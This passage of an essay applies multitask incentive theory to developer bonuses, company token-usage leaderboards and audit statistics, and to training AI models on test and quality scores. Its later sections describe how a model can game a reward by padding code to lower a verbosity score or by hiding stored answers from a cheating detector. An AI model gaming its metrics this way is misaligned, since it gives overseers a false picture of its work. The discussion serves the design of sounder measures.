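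Suppose the online shop pays its developers a weekly bonus for each finished feature. A feature takes four hours to write and one hour to check, and is worth $1,000. An unchecked feature costs $800 in later repairs on average. The shop can count features but can't see who checked them.

| Bonus per feature | Hours writing | Hours checking | Features | Unchecked | Value after repairs and bonuses |
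|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 8 | 8 | 0 | $8,000 |
| $25 | 36 | 7 | 9 | 2 | $7,175 |
| $100 | 44 | 0 | 11 | 11 | $1,100 |

The $100 bonus makes this developer work longer and finish 38% more features, but the shop loses 86% of the value. The hours are hypothetical, and the result depends on how much checking the developer gives up.

Holmström and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. If the measure is perfectly accurate, it simplifies to

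best bonus per measured hour = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and d is how many unmeasured hours the worker gives up for each extra measured one. If B₁ is $100, B₂ is $250 and d is 0.4, the best bonus is zero, even though the measure is perfect. If the two tasks help each other, as they might for a developer who finds that good tests make features quicker to write, d is negative and the best bonus is higher. With the same B₁ and B₂ and a d of −0.2, it would be $150.

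In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and detail, so is willing to divide it as the homeowner prefers. If the homeowner pays even slightly more for finishing early, every hour spent on detail costs the contractor money, and the contractor stops paying any attention to it. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee.

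Real contractors may take pride in their work, so a small bonus would rarely have such a drastic effect. But the model helps explain why bonuses for punctuality are uncommon in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. Holmström and Milgrom also point out that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully.

Another of their remedies is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. The shop could pay one developer a bonus for clearing routine tickets and give the reviewers a fixed salary. This works only if the tasks are separable, and a developer can't fully separate writing code from thinking about whether it is correct.

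### From paid workers to trained models

Training a model on a score resembles paying someone by output, because steps spent on anything the score omits earn the model nothing.

The comparison no longer holds when the employer wants to reverse the incentive. A company can cancel a harmful bonus, and its software developers will probably go back to checking their work. After the scoring stops, a model keeps the behaviour it has learned and can repeat it in tasks that nobody scores. The model's developer can weaken the incentive in advance by training for less time or by penalising large departures from the model's original behaviour, but either method may also reduce what the model learns.

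Measurement error also affects people and AI models differently. Workers in Holmström and Milgrom's model dislike uncertain pay, so a noisy measure calls for a smaller bonus. That reason doesn't apply to training an AI model, and random errors largely cancel out over thousands of training attempts, but errors that consistently favour the same fault do not. Training can reinforce a shortcut that works only once in a thousand attempts, whereas a person who submits ten changes a month might never discover it.

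The workers in the economic model also choose how to divide their effort, whereas training can change a model's behaviour without any such choice.

### Ranking staff by their use of AI

In 2026, several technology companies encouraged employees to compete over how many tokens they used. A token count measures how much AI someone uses. It is an even weaker proxy for useful work than lines of code, because someone can use millions of tokens and produce nothing.

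Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. An employee then built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some employees left agents working for hours to raise their totals. The top user's tokens would have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price of the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6.

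The leaderboard closed in April, two days after The Information reported on it. Meta said the employee alone had decided to close it. But 龙 reports in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* that Meta's official performance management system also tracked token use and AI-assisted coding, among hundreds of metrics.

In September, Meta told engineers in a memo that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Managers were to look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. A Meta spokesperson called this a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions. Some employees told WIRED they were relieved (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*). But Meta was also encouraging employees to try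 a new agent that uses more tokens than ordinary coding tools.

A usage count can also penalise people for being away. Drecksler (2026) describes a July lawsuit in which about two dozen employees say that Meta's May layoffs disadvantaged staff on medical or parental leave, who could not build up usage. Meta denies the allegations.

Amazon's Kirorank leaderboard scored employees by their activity on Kiro, its AI developer platform. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to move up the ranking. Amazon had closed the leaderboard by mid-June. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said it had created extra costs and asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of it.

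Amazon had said that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several employees feared that managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, including one who did so after managers complained about low AI use. So an employer's promise not to reward a metric may not stop people from treating it as a target.

OpenAI also had a leaderboard, and its heaviest user consumed 210 billion tokens in one week in March. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. The bills then made other companies more cautious. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use by June. A consultant quoted in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) gave the example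 of 20,000 developers at $200 a month each, or $4 million a month in total. Microsoft also set budget limits and told its engineers that it was not trying to maximise AI use, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

These rankings may have achieved one aim, which was to increase AI use. A long-serving Meta engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that this may have been the leaderboard's real purpose, and Amazon officially said it closed Kirorank because the ranking had already encouraged people to use the tools. If a company only wants its staff to try AI, usage is a reasonable measure for a few weeks, but it doesn't measure whether their work has improved. The news reports also rely mostly on anonymous employees, so nobody knows how much of the usage was wasted.

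Meta's internal figures show how different the results can look later in the process. Reuters' August investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), was based partly on internal documents. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), lists the following changes, the first of which is over a year.

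| Measure at Meta | Change |
|---|---|
| Changes to internal code | +220% |
| New or updated features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical incidents and possible data leaks | +40% |
| Time employees spent fixing them | +70% |

Features per code change fell by more than half (1.36 ÷ 3.20 = 0.43), and so did incidents per code change (1.40 ÷ 3.20 = 0.44). A manager with a target for incidents per code change would have appeared to succeed while employees spent 70% more time on repairs. The figures don't show that the token rankings caused these changes, since Meta was also reorganising its teams and using more autonomous agents.

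A target for the share of code written by AI would have a similar weakness. If a developer and an assistant each write 100 lines, the assistant's share is 50%. If the assistant pads its part to 300 lines, its share rises to 75% even though the code does nothing more. In the September memo, Meta said that agents now helped with 93% of its code changes but that adoption was not a goal in itself.

Amazon took a similar position in guidance published on 27 October. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes*, the guidance treats token use and code activity as useful signals but warns that setting targets for them may add cost or complexity. A sudden fall in AI use, for example, might mean that a tool has stopped working, which a manager can investigate without ranking anyone.

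### Hidden tests and random audits

A company that wants to reward results can keep some of its tests hidden. If developers and their AI assistants can't see the tests, they can't write code just to pass them. But hidden tests become less useful each time someone acts on the results. A developer who submits twenty versions and keeps the one with the best hidden score has partly fitted the code to those tests, even without seeing them. The company should limit how often anyone can check a hidden score and regularly replace some of the tests.

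The hidden tests may also be wrong. Lyu and colleagues found that teams building coding agents sometimes treat a test as the standard of correct behaviour just because it exists. Someone who knows the customers' needs should check a sample of the tests before the shop uses them to judge anyone's work.

To find faults that no test covers, the shop can audit a random sample of merged changes. An experienced developer reads each sampled change without knowing who wrote it or whether AI helped. Because the shop chooses the sample after the merge, authors can't save their careful work for the changes that someone will inspect. The reviewer may still recognise an author's style and will miss some faults.

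Auditing even a small share of changes can uncover repeated bad practice. If the shop audits 5% of changes and someone has made 20 faulty ones, the chance of auditing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, compared with 5% if they had made only one.

Penalties are a poor way to make up for a low audit rate. Suppose skipping a check helps a developer earn a $100 bonus, the company audits 5% of changes, and its reviewers notice 60% of the faults they see. The chance of being caught is 3%, so a fine would have to exceed $3,333 to remove the expected gain. Few employers could fairly impose that for what may have been an honest mistake, so lowering the bonus makes more sense.

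### How many changes to audit

Suppose the shop audits 100 random changes and finds that 8 are faulty. The best estimate of the fault rate is 8%, but chance could have made the sample unusually good or bad. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.08, n = 100 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 4% to 15%. The shop can rule out a rate of 30%, but it can't tell whether its code is better than that of a team with a rate of 5%.

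Comparing two groups takes a larger sample. To tell fault rates of p₁ and p₂ apart, the number of audits needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 5% and 10%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 audits in each group. The shop would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there was none. At half an hour each, the roughly 860 audits would take about 430 hours of experienced developers' time.

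The formula assumes that the samples are random, that faults occur independently of one another, and that reviewers classify every change correctly. The required sample size grows quickly when these assumptions fail or the difference is smaller.

| Comparison | Audits in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% against 20% | about 70 |
| 5% against 10% | about 430 |
| 5% against 10%, with a 90% chance of detection | about 580 |
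| 5% against 10%, but reviewers miss 40% of faulty changes | about 745 |
| 5% against 10%, with ten changes from each developer and a correlation of 0.1 between them | about 820 |
| 5% against 6% | about 8,150 |

In the fourth case, the reviewers would see rates of 3% and 6% instead of 5% and 10%, and the lower rates are harder to tell apart. The fifth case takes into account that a careless developer's changes tend to be faulty together, so ten audits of that person's work provide less information than audits of ten different people's work.

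A team that merges 100 changes a month would need more than four months to collect 430, even if it audited every one. It can still use a small audit to find serious problems and learn what causes them, but it shouldn't rank assistants or developers by the results. Several teams could combine their audits to compare two assistants if each team uses both for similar work.

The shop can also audit dangerous changes more often than harmless ones. Suppose it merges 20 payment changes and 80 documentation changes. It audits all 20 payment changes and finds 4 faulty, and audits 20 of the documentation changes and finds 1 faulty. The estimated total is 4 + 1 × (80 ÷ 20) = 8 faulty changes in 100, or 8%. Dividing the 5 faulty changes by the 40 audits would give 12.5%, which is too high because the audit included a larger share of the risky work.

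### Delayed measures and costs charged back

Some problems appear too late for any audit to catch. The shop could hold back part of a bonus for six months and pay it only if a feature has needed no major repair. Authors would then have a reason to care about what happens after the merge. But an author may change jobs within six months, and a feature may break because someone else changed the code around it. A fault that appears after seven months still wouldn't reduce the author's bonus. Delayed results are also hard to use in training AI models, because model developers want to score thousands of attempts without waiting months.

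Another option is to count extra work against the team that caused it. In the earlier gift-card example, the author saved two hours, but the reviewer and the maintainer lost three between them. If the shop counted those three hours against the author's team, the assistant would show a net loss of one hour instead of a gain of two, and the team would have a reason to write clearer code.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of ownership supports this idea. An employee with a strong incentive to produce may neglect the employer's machines. A contractor who owns the machines bears the cost of neglecting them, so it is safer to give the contractor strong incentives for output. A shared codebase is like the employer's machines, and counting later repairs against the people who wrote the code gives them some of an owner's incentive to take care of it.

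It also gives them an owner's risks. One team may pay for a fault that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, while another pays nothing for its faults because nobody uses its feature. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, worker ownership becomes less attractive as the asset's value becomes harder to predict. Teams may also argue about who caused an incident or avoid reporting it. The shop could limit these problems by charging teams for costs it can trace easily, such as review hours and reverted changes, and by paying for unusual accidents from a central budget.

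### Measures kept out of pay and training

A company can also keep some measures out of both pay and model training. It might tell developers the fault rate for the whole department but never calculate individual rates. Managers then have nothing to rank people by, which is more convincing than a promise not to look at individual rates. But the company then can't use the measure to find out which individuals need help.

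A measure kept out of the training score can still influence which model is released, such as when a developer trains 20 versions and picks the one that scores best on a hidden quality check. Luck will also have inflated that version's score. A fresh check used in neither training nor selection would give a fairer result.

Collecting the protected measures is pointless unless the company acts on them. It could agree in advance that a rise in the audited fault rate from 5% to 10% will lead to an investigation, a change of assistant or more time for review. None of these responses rewards any individual for making the rate look better, although the team that chose the assistant may still want it to look low.

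### Training on a quality metric

A developer could instead add the quality metric to the model's training reward, since training on tests alone leaves qualities such as brevity unprotected. But a broader score doesn't always help. SpecBench reported mixed results with extra visible tests.

When a metric becomes a target, the outcome depends on how the model can improve its score. Suppose a developer rewards low verbosity, which SlopCodeBench defines as the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A 200-line program with 60 such lines has a verbosity of 0.30.

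| Response | Wasteful lines | Total lines | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 30 wasteful lines | 30 | 170 | 0.18 |
| Add 140 unnecessary lines that match no pattern | 60 | 340 | 0.18 |

Both responses earn the same reward, but the second doubles the amount of code that still contains waste. Training will favour whichever response the model finds more often. The developer could close this loophole by also penalising length, but the model might then leave out useful error handling.

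Random error and exploitable error have different effects. If half the variation in a metric comes from real quality and half from independent random error, work that scores 10 points above average will typically be about 5 points better than average. Choosing high-scoring work still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores. A model that learns to exploit error in the metric can raise its score by 10 points while the quality of its work stays the same or falls.

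Using a cheating detector to set a model's reward carries a similar risk. A model that loses points whenever the detector finds stored answers in its code may stop storing them, or it may learn to store them in a form the detector doesn't recognise. Detected cheating would fall in both cases, so the fall wouldn't show which had happened.

A developer could test whether a quality metric still tracks quality after a model is trained on it by again training two copies of a model, adding the verbosity penalty to only one copy's reward. Maintainers would judge random samples of both copies' code without knowing which copy wrote them, and another agent would attempt the same next change on each version. If verbosity fell and the next change became easier, the metric would have kept some of its value. If only verbosity fell, the model would probably have learned to lower its verbosity score without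 making the code easier to change.

The improvements made by Chen and colleagues' AI research agents generalised when the agents had several benchmarks to optimise, but not when they had only one. This evidence is indirect. The agents were choosing methods for other models, not being trained on the benchmarks, so the result may not carry over exactly to training a model with a reward. A developer who puts several quality measures into a reward should still keep at least one out, and will need a new one if that measure is later added to the reward.
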